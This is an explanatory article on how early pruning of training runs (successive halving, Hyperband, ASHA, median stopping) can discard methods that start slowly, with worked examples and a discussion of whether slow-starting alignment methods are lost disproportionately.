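# Early stopping of research runs and alignment methods that start slowly

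## Judging a method before its training is finished

Early discarding, in machine learning, means dropping a candidate method because its partial training run scores worse than those of its rivals. Researchers and autonomous AI research agents do this to save computing time. Its known weakness is that some methods trail a rival at first and beat it by the end. The worry for AI safety is that if the methods that make AI systems behave well tend to show their benefits late, early discarding will also discard safety methods without anyone noticing.

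Suppose a team with one GPU is choosing between two training methods for making a small language model less deceptive. It trains a copy of the model with each method for thirty minutes, then tests both copies on the same questions. The first method closes 20 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, and the second closes 12 per cent. The team keeps the first method, deletes the second and moves on to its next idea.

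The scores are invented, but the procedure is modelled on a real study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic and its fellows programme. In that study, AI agents looked for training methods to counter ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. Each method got about thirty minutes of training on one H200 (a data-centre graphics processor) and was then ranked against the others on a leaderboard.

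The imaginary team doesn't know what the second method would have scored after a day. Given its score of 12 per cent after half an hour, it might have levelled off at 15 per cent, or overtaken the first method after two hours and finished at 60 per cent.

A method's learning curve is its score plotted against the amount of training, data or compute it has received. Mohr and van Rijn's *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) writes it as a function C(a, s, t), the average error of learning algorithm *a* after *t* steps or minutes of training on *s* examples. The team in the example compared two curves at the same *t* and assumed they would finish in the same order. A candidate's training budget is the time, steps or compute it gets before anyone judges it. A proxy run is a small or short experiment used to choose a method for a larger one. Tornede, Tornede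 and colleagues' *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2022) states that such a measurement has to put the candidates in the right order. The scores themselves can be far off as long as the order is right. An alignment method is a training method or data intervention meant to make a model behave as its developers and users intend.

A slow starter is a method that scores worse than a rival on a short run but better on the full run, a switch called a rank reversal. A clear recent example comes from outside safety research. Most language-model training begins with a warmup, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) climbs from zero to its peak. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained small models with warmups of many lengths. At high peak rates, a longer warmup could give worse results early and better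 results later, and in one pair of healthy runs the order reversed after both warmups had ended. In their best 128,000-step runs, warmup took up 23 to 39 per cent of training.

Their explanation splits the remaining error into two parts. After T steps, W of them warmup, the loss in excess of its minimum is

A·e^(−ρT + dW) + B·e^(−σT − aW)

where all the constants are positive and, at high peak rates, ρ is larger than σ. The first term is error that full-rate training removes quickly. Every step of warmup delays that work, hence the +dW. The second term is error in directions where the full rate is almost too large to be stable, so that full-rate steps barely shrink it and the gentler warmup steps do most of the work, hence the −aW. While the first term dominates, a long warmup looks like wasted time. But the first term also dies away faster, and what it leaves behind is the second, which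 the long warmup has made smaller. Anyone who compared the two schedules at an early checkpoint would have picked the wrong one.

### Three decisions that resemble early discarding

The phrase "early stopping" usually has a different meaning in machine learning. A team has settled on a method, trains it, and watches its score on validation examples, which the training does not use. When that score flattens or starts to fall, because the model has begun to memorise its training data, the team stops and keeps the best version so far. Mohr and van Rijn separate the two practices by what each compares. Early stopping sets a run against its own recent past, while early discarding sets it against another method. They call discarding the more aggressive of the two, because it does not wait for the curve to level off. A slow starter can survive early stopping for as long as it keeps improving, however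 far behind it is. (It is not perfectly safe, since some curves have a flat stretch in the middle.)

Teams also stop runs that have diverged, meaning that the loss has blown up and the model is no longer learning. Topollai and Choromanska measured convergence separately from final quality, by finding the shortest warmup with which at least one run converged. It was often far shorter than the warmup that gave the lowest loss, so a run can converge with a warmup too short to give the lowest loss. Stopping a diverged run loses little, but concluding that the method is bad is riskier. At some high learning rates, every run with a warmup of 1,000 steps or fewer failed, yet high rates with much longer warmups were among the best settings they found.

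Teams also decide whether to end or redirect whole research programmes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) described how Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms inside neural networks, and towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues lowered the priority of their fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable pieces, after it did worse than much simpler classifiers called linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Either team may have given up too soon. But both based their decisions on reasons they published rather than on a comparison of learning curves, so evidence about how often training curves cross has little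 bearing on whether they were right.

### Why anyone prunes

Suppose a team has 100 candidate methods. Training them all to the end takes 100 full runs of compute. Training each for one per cent of the full length and then finishing the best five takes about six. The team could instead use the compute for 100 full runs to screen 9,500 candidates at one per cent and finish the best five. If good ideas are rare, this wider search may well find a better method, even though it discards some good ones. But the team rejects 95 methods in the first case, and 9,495 in the second, after only one per cent of their training.

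Real searches work in much the same way. Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, tested a rule that trains each of 200 candidate configurations for a single epoch (one pass through the training data) and then trains only the best three to completion. With full runs of 100 epochs, this takes about 500 epochs instead of 20,000. More elaborate rules prune in stages. Successive halving, for example, repeatedly keeps a fixed top fraction of the candidates and trains them further. Chen and colleagues' agents scored roughly 150 methods in a search. At half an hour each, that takes about 75 hours on one processor, compared with 3,600 hours at a day each.

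*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6 per cent going to the final training runs of released models. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The estimates have wide error bars, and the remaining spending covers synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments, so the amount spent on proxy runs can't be worked out from them. Still, these figures make it hard to imagine any of these companies giving every idea a full-length trial.

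### The argument in five premises

The worry about alignment methods needs more than the fact that slow starters exist. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. Research pipelines drop methods on early scores.
2. Early rankings often differ from final ones.
3. Extrapolation (predicting a run's final score from its early learning curve) and hedging (keeping some laggards in the race as insurance) do not repair the error.
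4. Alignment methods are slow starters more often than the methods they compete with.
5. Pipelines rarely try a dropped method again.

Therefore research systematically loses slow-starting alignment methods.

The word "systematically" is justified only if the fourth premise is true. Otherwise, pruning loses the same share of good methods of every kind. Suppose, using made-up figures, that pruning discards 90 per cent of the good methods that start slowly and 10 per cent of those that start fast. If a fifth of good methods start slowly, in alignment and everywhere else, pruning loses 26 per cent of the good methods in both groups. That is a real loss, but it affects machine learning in general and leaves safety no worse off relative to other areas. If instead half of the good alignment methods start slowly, and the share elsewhere stays at a fifth, pruning loses 50 per cent of the good alignment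 methods and still 26 per cent of the others. The pruning rule then puts safety at a relative disadvantage, even though nobody intended it to.

The premise that alignment methods start more slowly than the methods they compete with can be read in two ways. It applies as it stands when a developer weighs a safety method against a data recipe that raises general capability. On Chen and colleagues' leaderboard, every entry is an alignment method, so the premise has to mean something narrower, for instance that methods with a deep and lasting effect start more slowly than methods with a shallow one. Evidence for one version may not support the other.

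Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The code, instructions and logs of actual projects can settle whether pipelines drop methods because of early scores. For example, when Chen and colleagues started some agents from a human researcher's idea, the instructions let an agent abandon that idea once another clearly won, provided the first had had "a fair try". The logs could show how many half-hour runs counted as a fair try.

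The claim that early rankings mislead should be tested on complete learning curves, including those of candidates a pruning rule would have dropped. Published results are mixed. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied procedures that tune the learning rate automatically by looking about 100 steps ahead, and found that they chose rates too small by several orders of magnitude. They called this short-horizon bias, a term now also used for the general tendency to discard slow starters. Egele and colleagues use the term and share the concern, but found that stopping every candidate after one epoch often reduced final performance only slightly. They tested simple fully connected networks, which are very different from language models, but their result is a reason not to assume that reversals are common wherever they are possible.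 Counting reversals is also not enough, because a swap between the candidates in fortieth and forty-first place does no harm. The test should measure whether the eventual winner made the cut and, if it did not, how much worse the survivor is.

Extrapolation is easier to test, because a researcher can hide the later part of a finished curve, predict it, and check how well a decision based on the prediction would have turned out. Topollai and Choromanska did this for warmup, fitting a formula to the first 32,000 steps and using it to choose a warmup for 128,000. The resulting loss was on average within about 0.003 of the lowest that any tested warmup reached. This is evidence against the third premise, though in a setting for which they had derived a formula in advance. Hedging needs a different test, which compares how many late winners it saves from being stopped with how much compute it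 uses on runs that never catch up.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. It requires training curves for alignment methods and their actual competitors, on the same models and with the same budgets, and enough of them to compare how often each kind of method starts behind. A single safety technique whose benefits arrive late is not enough, just as one long warmup does not show that optimisation tricks in general start slowly.

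Tools exist for returning to a dropped method, but we would again need records to know whether anyone does. Mohr and van Rijn describe "diagonal" searches, which can leave a candidate and continue it later. Tornede and colleagues point to one such method, Freeze-Thaw optimisation, which pauses a run and resumes it if the candidate starts to look attractive again. In Chen and colleagues' system, each round starts a fresh session, and the agent relies on a memory file of what it has tried and how each attempt scored. That file would list a slow starter with its thirty-minute score, and a researcher could check the logs to see whether any agent ever gave it a longer run.

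## How successive halving eliminates a slow starter

The common pruning rules are simple enough to work through by hand, so we can see without project logs how one can lose a slow starter. The best known is successive halving, which keeps a fixed top fraction of the candidates at each rung. A rung is a point at which a team compares the candidates and drops some of them.

In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) applied the rule, which came from an older problem in statistics, to hyperparameter tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate. Their version is called successive halving because it dropped the worst half of the runs at each rung. Later versions usually keep the best third or quarter.

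Successive halving might start with 81 candidates and keep the best third at each rung, with rungs at 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units of training, where 81 units is a full run. All 81 candidates train for one unit, and the best 27 go on to three units. The best 9 go on to nine units, the best 3 to 27, and the last one gets a full run. The number of candidates falls to a third each time the run length triples, so every rung uses 81 units. The five rungs together use 405 units, as much as five full runs, whereas training all 81 candidates to the end would use 6,561.

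That total applies if survivors restart from scratch at every rung. If the team saves each model and resumes it, each rung after the first uses 54 units instead of 81, and the total falls to 297. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, teaches the rule with the same numbers but picks the winner at the 27-unit rung, so the total with restarts is 324.

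### Two curves that cross at 25 units

In this example, the schedule includes two kinds of method. After t units of training, the fast method has a loss of 3.0 + t^(−1/2) and the slow one has a loss of 2.8 + 2t^(−1/2). The slow method's loss is higher at first but approaches a lower limit. The two losses are equal when t^(−1/2) = 0.2, or t = 25, and after that the slow method has the lower loss.

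| Units of training | Candidates compared | Fast method's loss | Slow method's loss | Slow method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 4.000 | 4.800 | −0.800 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.577 | 3.955 | −0.377 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.333 | 3.467 | −0.133 |
| 27 | 3 | 3.192 | 3.185 | +0.008 |
| 81 | 1 | 3.111 | 3.022 | +0.089 |

If the other 80 candidates all behave like the fast method, the slow one comes last at the first rung, and the team drops it after one eighty-first of a full run. If the team had kept it, it would have come last again at 3 and 9 units and taken the lead only at 27. The search ends with a loss of 3.111, although the slow method could have reached 3.022.

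Whether the slow method survives depends on its rivals as well as on its own learning curve. If only two of its rivals are fast and the other 78 are poor, it ranks third at 1, 3 and 9 units, survives the cut from nine candidates to three, and wins at 27 units. With one more fast rival, it ranks fourth at 9 units and is eliminated. Successive halving is therefore most likely to eliminate a slow starter when many of its rivals are decent methods that learn quickly, as is presumably the case in a well-explored research area.

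In the table, the slow method's deficit shrinks from 0.80 to 0.38 to 0.13, and anyone who plotted it would suspect that the curves were about to cross. But successive halving uses only each candidate's latest score, as Mohr and van Rijn point out. A team could instead rank candidates by predicted final scores, but in the experiments of *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (2025), the gain did not justify the full-length runs needed to train the predictor.

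### Hyperband's hedge

A team using successive halving has to choose how many candidates to start with. For a fixed budget, more candidates means less training for each before the first cut. The right balance depends on how soon the scores become informative, which the team doesn't know in advance. Hyperband (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) therefore tries several balances by running successive halving repeatedly. Each run, called a bracket, starts with fewer candidates and has a later first rung than the one before.

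With a full run of 81 units and a keep-one-third rule there are five brackets, which the formula numbers from s = 4 down to s = 0. Bracket s makes its first comparison at 81/3^s units and starts with

n_s = ⌈5 × 3^s / (s + 1)⌉

candidates, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. That gives 81 candidates first judged at 1 unit, 34 at 3 units, 15 at 9 units, 8 at 27 units and 5 at 81 units. The last bracket does no pruning at all and amounts to random search.

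In the two-curve example, only the last two brackets make their first comparison after the crossing at 25 units. They hold 13 of the 143 candidates, about 9 per cent. The worked table in the Hyperband paper has slightly smaller brackets than the formula gives, but the share is almost the same, at 11 of 128. Protecting slow starters this way also takes a lot of training. With restarts, the five brackets use about 1,900 units in total, and those 13 candidates account for 41 per cent of that.

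How much this helps depends on how common slow starters are. Each bracket draws new candidates at random, so if one candidate in ten is a slow starter, the two late brackets have a 75 per cent chance of including at least one. If one in a hundred is, the chance is 12 per cent. A slow starter in those brackets will beat the fast methods, because Hyperband returns the candidate with the lowest loss seen in any bracket. But if an aggressive bracket eliminates a slow starter, Hyperband doesn't try it again in a gentler one.

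The same paper's experiments are evidence that this insurance is often unnecessary. In all but two of them, repeating the most aggressive bracket worked better than running the full Hyperband cycle. Li and colleagues write that "in hindsight, we should have just run" that bracket, and they judge aggressive stopping to be generally safe for neural networks. In one of the exceptions, a small digit-recognition network, the best bracket gave each configuration three passes through the data before the first elimination, instead of one.

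These results count against the idea that early pruning is usually a mistake, at least for the small image classifiers and kernel methods tested. They are weaker evidence about slow starters, because the candidates were mostly different settings of one method and the experiments measured the error reached for a given amount of computing. A pruning rule can do very well on that measure while eliminating every slow starter, if the extra candidates it tries include enough good fast ones.

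The paper also explains that short runs can mislead when a setting's best value depends on how much training or data the candidate gets. A random forest, for instance, should have deeper trees when it has more data, so a small sample favours a depth limit that is too low for the full dataset. Li and colleagues advise replacing such a setting with one that depends less on scale, such as the minimum number of examples in each leaf.

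### Asynchronous halving and the median rule

Plain successive halving can't eliminate any candidates on a rung until all of them have finished, so processors that finish early sit idle. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives this idle time as the reason for the asynchronous version, ASHA, which Li, Jamieson and colleagues introduced in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018). In ASHA, a free processor takes a candidate that ranks in the top fraction of the results so far on its rung and trains it up to the next rung. If no candidate qualifies, the processor starts a new one on the bottom rung.

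ASHA promotes some candidates that would have missed the cut if it had waited for everyone to finish. Its inventors expect roughly √n of these among n results on the first rung, so about 9 in 81, or 100 in 10,000. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that they usually do little harm, partly because rankings tend to stay fairly consistent from rung to rung. A slow starter's ranking would improve with more training, but it never gets promoted. ASHA leaves it on its rung, where it can still qualify if later arrivals do worse, but it is judged on its old score, which will never be good enough in a field of fast methods.

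The default settings matter more to a slow starter than the asynchrony does. For production use, the ASHA paper recommends keeping the top quarter at each rung and running only the three most aggressive of five brackets. To save time, it omits the two that start at a quarter of a full run and at a full run. The least aggressive remaining bracket makes its first cut at one sixteenth of a full run and its second at one quarter. In the example, the curves cross at 31 per cent of a full run, so the slow method would be behind at every cut in all three brackets. No candidates would be judged late, compared with 9 per cent under Hyperband.

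The median stopping rule has no rungs. In the version *Open Source Vizier* (2022) describes, the tuning service stops a candidate at a given point if its best score so far is worse than the median of the completed candidates' average scores up to that point. This rule is surprisingly lenient toward the slow method in the example, because the fast methods' averages include their own poor early scores. If every completed candidate is fast and each reports a score after every unit, the slow one risks being stopped only during its first six units.

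Small changes to the rule remove that leniency. The version in *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (2020) compares the current score with the median score at the same point, without averaging, so the slow method is at risk until the curves cross at 25. The paper notes that a seemingly poor candidate can eventually become the best one, so the service makes no stopping decisions until a run has passed a minimum length. Amazon's engineers also tried letting ten candidates finish before switching the rule on, but dropped this because it improved the final result only slightly and saved less time. When they tuned a linear model on a large news dataset, early stopping led to a similar loss in less time.

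Ray, an open-source library for distributed computing, also has a grace period before it stops any run. But it averages only the scores reported since the grace period ended, so the fast methods' bad early scores are left out of the comparison. The slow method would need a grace period of 25 units to be safe.

### What the theory guarantees

Jamieson and Talwalkar worked out when an early comparison is certain to be right. They assume that each candidate's loss approaches some limit, but nothing about how quickly or smoothly it gets there. The limit for candidate i is ν_i, and its envelope γ_i(t) is the greatest distance between its loss and ν_i at time t or later.

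If the losses of two methods approach limits that differ by Δ, comparing their current losses reliably identifies the better method once each loss is less than Δ/2 from its own limit. At worst, the better method's loss is almost Δ/2 above its limit and the other's is almost Δ/2 below, but the better method's loss is still lower.

In the example the limits are 3.0 and 2.8, so the comparison is guaranteed to be right only once each method is within 0.1 of its limit. The fast method gets there at 100 units, since 1/√100 = 0.1, and the slow one at 400, since 2/√400 = 0.1. The guarantee therefore starts at 400 units, but a full run is only 81. In this example the comparison is already right once the curves have crossed, at 25 units. The guarantee requires much longer runs because it has to cover every pair of curves with the same envelopes, including pairs that approach their limits from opposite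 sides, whereas both curves here come down from above.

A team that will stop training at 81 units might reasonably ignore limits it will never reach. It can apply the same reasoning to the scores at 81 units, as the Hyperband paper does for runs with a fixed maximum length. The final gap is then 0.089, and the guarantee holds from 57 units, which is within a full run but well past the 27-unit rung.

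Jamieson and Talwalkar's main theorem turns the half-gap condition into a budget for the whole search. Number the n candidates from the best limit to the worst. Successive halving that keeps half at each rung is certain to return the best one if its total budget is larger than

2⌈log₂ n⌉ × max over i ≥ 2 of i × (1 + γ̄⁻¹((ν_i − ν_1)/2))

Here γ̄ is the widest of the candidates' envelopes at each moment, and γ̄⁻¹(x) is the time that envelope takes to narrow to x. For one slow method among 80 fast ones, this comes to 2 × 7 × 81 × 401, or about 455,000 units, compared with 405 units for the schedule at the start of this section.

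A companion theorem guarantees the right answer with only 32,400 units if the team gives all 81 candidates the same amount of training. Successive halving gains its advantage by using little training to rule out rivals that are far worse than the best candidate. Here all 80 rivals are equally close to the best, so it has no such rivals to rule out.

The theorem guarantees that the search will find the best candidate, however slowly it learns, if the budget is large enough. A team that doesn't know the required budget can start with a small one and double it each time, using in total no more than twice what was needed. But the team can't tell when the budget is large enough. Jamieson and Talwalkar note that without a known rate of convergence, nobody can ever reject the possibility that a given candidate is the best, or verify that it is. A method that has looked mediocre for 81 units might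 still overtake all the others at 10,000.

Successive halving is guaranteed never to do much worse than giving every candidate equal training, but the guarantee refers to the worst case for equal training, which can be very bad. An equal split of 405 units gives each candidate five, and the theory then guarantees only that the chosen method's limit is no more than 1.8 worse than the best. The two methods differ by only 0.2, so the bound is true but doesn't rule out choosing the worse one. The bound for successive halving is looser still.

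Successive halving still works well in practice. When Jamieson and Talwalkar tuned a kernel classifier with 100 candidate settings, it reached the same low error as equal allocation more than ten times faster. On a film-recommendation dataset, equal allocation took two to eight times as long to reach a given error. Since the guarantee requires larger budgets than anyone uses, these speedups must come from the shapes of the curves, and they will carry over to other problems only if the curves there cross as rarely or as early.

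### Random and systematic misranking

An early ranking can also be wrong by chance. The result of a training run depends partly on its random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of its data, so a worse method sometimes scores higher because of its seed. This is random misranking, and averaging over more seeds reduces it. In systematic misranking, the methods' average curves are in the wrong order at the time of the comparison, so running more seeds does not correct the ranking.

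Jamieson and Talwalkar's title refers to this difference. In a stochastic problem, each measurement is a random draw around a fixed average, and the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of draws. In a non-stochastic problem, the score itself changes, and only further training brings it closer to its limit. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) uses successive halving to choose among finished AI software-engineering agents by running them on more and more test tasks, which is much closer to a stochastic problem. Finished agents do not improve during testing, so none of them can be a slow starter, and further tasks make the ranking more accurate.

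Suppose that in the two-curve example the loss varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure). At nine units the slow method is behind by 0.133 on average. With one run of each method, it comes out ahead by chance 17 per cent of the time. With 25 seeds each, that happens about once in a million comparisons. A team that runs more seeds is therefore almost certain to drop the better method, and its statistics will appear to support the decision.

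At 27 units the slow method is now ahead on average, but by only 0.008, and comparing one run of each method picks it 52 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would take about 950 seeds of each method. Training one seed of each to 81 units gets the order right 74 per cent of the time.

In real searches, a candidate's result depends on both its settings and its random seed, and the seed matters most near the top of the ranking. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared the two effects across many pairings of an algorithm with a dataset in continuous control (tasks such as moving a simulated robot). In 92 per cent of the pairings, changing the settings affected the result more than changing the seed did. Among the best quarter of settings, though, the two mattered about equally. If that holds for other searches, one seed is often enough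 to eliminate bad candidates at the first rung, and extra seeds are more useful for the last few survivors.

Successive halving can misrank algorithms so systematically that it does worse than chance. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, ran it on measured learning curves of standard classification algorithms, using the amount of training data in place of training time. Among five algorithms chosen because their curves rarely cross, it almost always picked the best or second best. Among five whose curves often cross, with a first comparison at 16 training examples, it missed both of the top two about 80 per cent of the time. A random pick would miss them only 60 per cent of the time.

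Noise alone can't explain that result, because at most it makes a ranking random. The early scores must have been systematically misleading. Yan and colleagues selected the second group for its crossings, so the 80 per cent doesn't show how often this happens in an ordinary search. They found that moving the first comparison from 16 examples to 59 narrowed the difference between the two groups.

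## How often the early leader loses by the end of training

Yan and colleagues picked their five classifiers because their learning curves cross, so reversals may be rarer in an ordinary search, or may do no harm. The strongest evidence that reversals seldom do harm comes from Egele and colleagues, whose rule trains every candidate for one epoch and then trains only the best three to completion.

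They tested the rule on 17 tasks. Most used tabular data, such as bank marketing records or chess endgames, and one used the MNIST set of handwritten digits. For each of the 13 classification tasks, they trained about 1,000 randomly configured networks for 100 epochs and stored the curves. For the four regression tasks, they took curves from an existing benchmark. They could then feed the same stream of 200 candidates to different pruning rules and compare each outcome with the result of fully training all 200.

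Judging the candidates after one epoch usually made final performance only slightly worse, and on some tasks no worse at all. On at least four of the classification tasks, the drop was statistically significant.

More elaborate rules rarely did better than training every candidate for the same fixed number of epochs. Egele and colleagues compared three of them with this simple rule, setting the fixed number anywhere from 1 to 100. They ran each rule at many levels of aggressiveness and measured how much of the available range of trade-offs between error and training time it covered. The fixed number of epochs came first on 16 of the 17 tasks. A version of successive halving that handles candidates one at a time was second on average.

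The other two rules used extrapolation. One fits a formula to the learning curve so far and drops a candidate once it will probably finish behind the current best. It used about a tenth of the epochs that full training needs, but this number was almost the same whether the researchers required 50 or 95 per cent confidence to drop a candidate. They took this as a sign that the method's predictions were too certain, and even at 95 per cent it sometimes ended with a worse network. On five tasks, the one-epoch rule used roughly half as much training as this method without a significant loss in performance. The other rule used a neural network already trained on artificial learning curves. Its predictions for unfinished runs were so optimistic that it stopped hardly any of them.

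A one-epoch rule could not do this well if curves often crossed in a way that mattered. Egele and colleagues coloured the stored curves by final rank and found that, on every task, some of the eventual best networks were already among the best after one epoch. This doesn't mean that curves never cross, and, as in the Hyperband experiments, a good final score doesn't show how many slow starters the search discarded.

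The candidates were also unusually easy to tell apart. Learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 10, and networks had between 1 and 20 layers, so many configurations never worked. On three tasks, about 80 per cent of the networks did worse than a rule that always gives the same answer. One epoch is enough to identify these failures, but a team choosing among a dozen sensible methods has few of them to rule out.

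The networks were also small and fully connected, with at most a few hundred units per layer. The candidates were different settings of one kind of network, not new training methods. The rule kept three finalists, so the eventual winner only had to be in the top three after one epoch. Epochs are also an awkward unit for language models, which are often trained on most of their pretraining data only once. For them, one epoch is close to a whole run, and the equivalent early cut would come after the first hundredth of the run.

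### Curves over data size

Yan and colleagues' database, LCDB 1.1, appears to point the other way. It holds curves for more than twenty standard learning algorithms on 265 datasets, and their main analysis covers the 72 most carefully curated datasets. They called a curve ill-behaved if error rises anywhere as the training data grows, or if the curve is not convex, meaning that improvement speeds up somewhere when it should be slowing. They found that 14.3 per cent of the curves were significantly ill-behaved. The same tests found 8.1 per cent in the previous version of the database, which measured each curve at fewer points.

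A few algorithms account for most of the ill-behaved curves. Across all 265 datasets, 58 per cent of the curves for a support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel were ill-behaved, as were 38 per cent of those for linear discriminant analysis. The figure was below 2 per cent for decision trees and gradient boosting.

The 14 per cent figure is not the rate at which early leaders lose. The curves in the two-curve example cross even though both fall smoothly and taper off, and a poor algorithm can have a very irregular curve without ever overtaking a good one.

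Another difficulty is that these curves plot performance against training set size, not training steps. Each point is a separate model trained to the end on that many examples, whereas each point on a curve over training steps is the same model a little later. Some of the irregularities in LCDB 1.1 have no counterpart in curves over training steps. For example, linear discriminant analysis does worst when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of input features, and a run on a fixed dataset never passes through that point. Several bumps in the neural network curves came from a software detail that, at certain dataset sizes, left only one or a few examples in the last batch of each epoch, which disrupted training.

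So LCDB 1.1 provides little evidence about stopping a run early, but it is relevant to proxy runs that save time by using a small sample of the data. In the successive-halving test, the damage depended on the size of the first sample.

Language-model pretraining falls between the two cases. The model sees most of its data once, so a longer run also uses more data. A researcher who wants to compare methods early can look at a checkpoint partway through a long run or complete a separate short run. Either approach can lead the researcher to choose the wrong method, but for different reasons.

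### Checkpoints from unfinished runs

The best-documented reversals in language-model training concern optimisers, the rules that turn each gradient into a change in the model's weights. AdamW has been the standard choice for years, and the inventors of newer optimisers have often claimed that theirs train models up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The training runs were one to eight times the "Chinchilla-optimal" length, the conventional standard of about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter.

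They found that the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times while the learning rate decays. Early losses also exaggerated the gaps between optimisers, and many optimisers improved quickly at first and then levelled off. They advise comparing optimisers only at the end of training.

The last part of the learning-rate decay removed most of an early lead in an experiment from *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (Everett and Qiu, 2026). Everett and Qiu trained a 51-million-parameter model for eight times the conventional length with two schedules of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. One schedule applied it evenly and the other concentrated it early in the run, with the same total shrinkage. The early schedule pulled ahead during training. When the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, AdamW's final loss was 0.032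 lower under the early schedule. When the rate fell to zero, the difference was 0.001.

### Short-horizon bias

Wu and colleagues, who described short-horizon bias, gave a general explanation of such effects. Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss immediately but slows all later progress. They worked this out on a simple noisy problem, and a small version with invented numbers shows the effect.

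Suppose the loss is ½(h₁x₁² + h₂x₂²), where x₁ and x₂ are the model's errors in two directions. The first direction is steep (h₁ = 1) and its gradient is noisy. The second is shallow (h₂ = 0.001) and has no noise. One training step at learning rate α changes the average squared error in a direction with steepness h as follows:

new x² = (1 − αh)² × old x² + α²σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 1 in the steep direction and 0 in the shallow one. In the steep direction the noise keeps the error from ever reaching zero. It settles at a level that contributes 0.167 to the loss when α is 0.5, and only 0.013 when α is 0.05. In the shallow direction there is no such floor, but progress is slow. The error's contribution shrinks by about 0.1 per cent per step at the high rate and 0.01 per cent at the low one.

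Suppose a run has settled at the high rate of 0.5, with 1.0 of loss still to remove in the shallow direction. The team can keep that rate or cut it to 0.05.

| Steps after the decision | Loss if the rate stays high | Loss if the team cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.118 | 1.009 |
| 100 | 1.071 | 1.003 |
| 200 | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0.534 | 0.918 |

Anyone who compares the runs after only 50 or 100 steps will choose to cut the learning rate. The run without the cut takes the lead after about 190 steps, and by 1,000 steps the cut has proved a serious mistake. The automatic tuning procedures that Wu and colleagues studied made the same mistake.

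Keeping the high rate for 950 steps and cutting it for the last 50 works better still, giving a loss of 0.398. Language-model developers similarly let the learning rate decay towards the end of a run. A checkpoint from the middle of the run is therefore taken before each method has benefited from the decay. If one optimiser takes noisier steps than another, it will look worse at the checkpoint and then gain more from the decay. This would explain why Wen and colleagues' curves crossed where they did, although the toy problem is much too simple to prove it.

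A team can avoid this error by letting the learning rate decay fully in its short runs too, so that it compares only finished runs.

### Short runs that are finished

Even short runs that finish can make the wrong method look better. Everett and Qiu compared two common ways of lowering the learning rate to zero. Linear decay lowers it by the same amount at every step. Cosine decay follows half a cosine wave, so the rate spends longer near its peak and near zero. A quarter of the way through the decay, the rate is at 75 per cent of its peak under linear decay and 85 per cent under cosine. Three quarters of the way through, it is at 25 per cent under linear and 15 per cent under cosine.

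They trained the 51-million-parameter model at one, eight and 32 times the conventional length with four different optimisers, and retuned the peak learning rate and weight decay for every combination. With all four optimisers, linear decay gave the lower loss at the conventional length, but cosine decay gave the lower loss at eight and 32 times that length.

Every run here finished, and none used settings carried over from a different length. Even so, a careful team that chose its schedule on runs of conventional length would have picked linear decay, which was the wrong choice for the longer runs. The toy problem suggests this may be because time at a high learning rate helps more in a long run, but Everett and Qiu did not test the cause. They used one small model and one random seed per configuration. The results agreed across four optimisers, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but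 large models may behave differently.

In the same study, an optimiser called ADANA clearly started slowly. At twice the conventional training length, Muon, one of the fastest newer optimisers, needed about 60 per cent as many tokens as ADANA to reach the same loss. ADANA narrowed the gap as training got longer. At the longest lengths tested, up to 256 times the conventional one, it overtook Muon and came close to SOAP, another fast newer optimiser.

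With the best settings Everett and Qiu found, the number of tokens AdamW needs to match ADANA grows as the training length to the power 1.15 to 1.20, so each doubling of the run increases ADANA's advantage over AdamW by 11 to 15 per cent. Muon's advantage over AdamW stays roughly constant. If both trends hold, ADANA should catch up with Muon at between 20 and 70 times the conventional training length. A team planning a run of 128 times the conventional length and screening at twice that length, one sixty-fourth of the full run, would have dropped ADANA while it was still behind Muon.

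Most optimisers average gradient information over a fixed number of recent steps, but ADANA lengthens its average as training goes on, which may explain its slow start. A long average can pick out weak, persistent signals from the noise, and these may be most of what is left to learn late in training. But it reacts slowly, which is a handicap early on, when the gradients change quickly. The other optimisers showed the same pattern when Everett and Qiu tuned their averages separately for each training length. AdamW's best averaging window grew from 20 steps at the conventional length to 1,280 at 128 times that length.

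Some rivals overtake Muon in longer runs. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimiser at one to four times the conventional length, but SOAP and a related optimiser called Kron were ahead at eight times. At 16 times, SOAP beat Muon on both models they tried.

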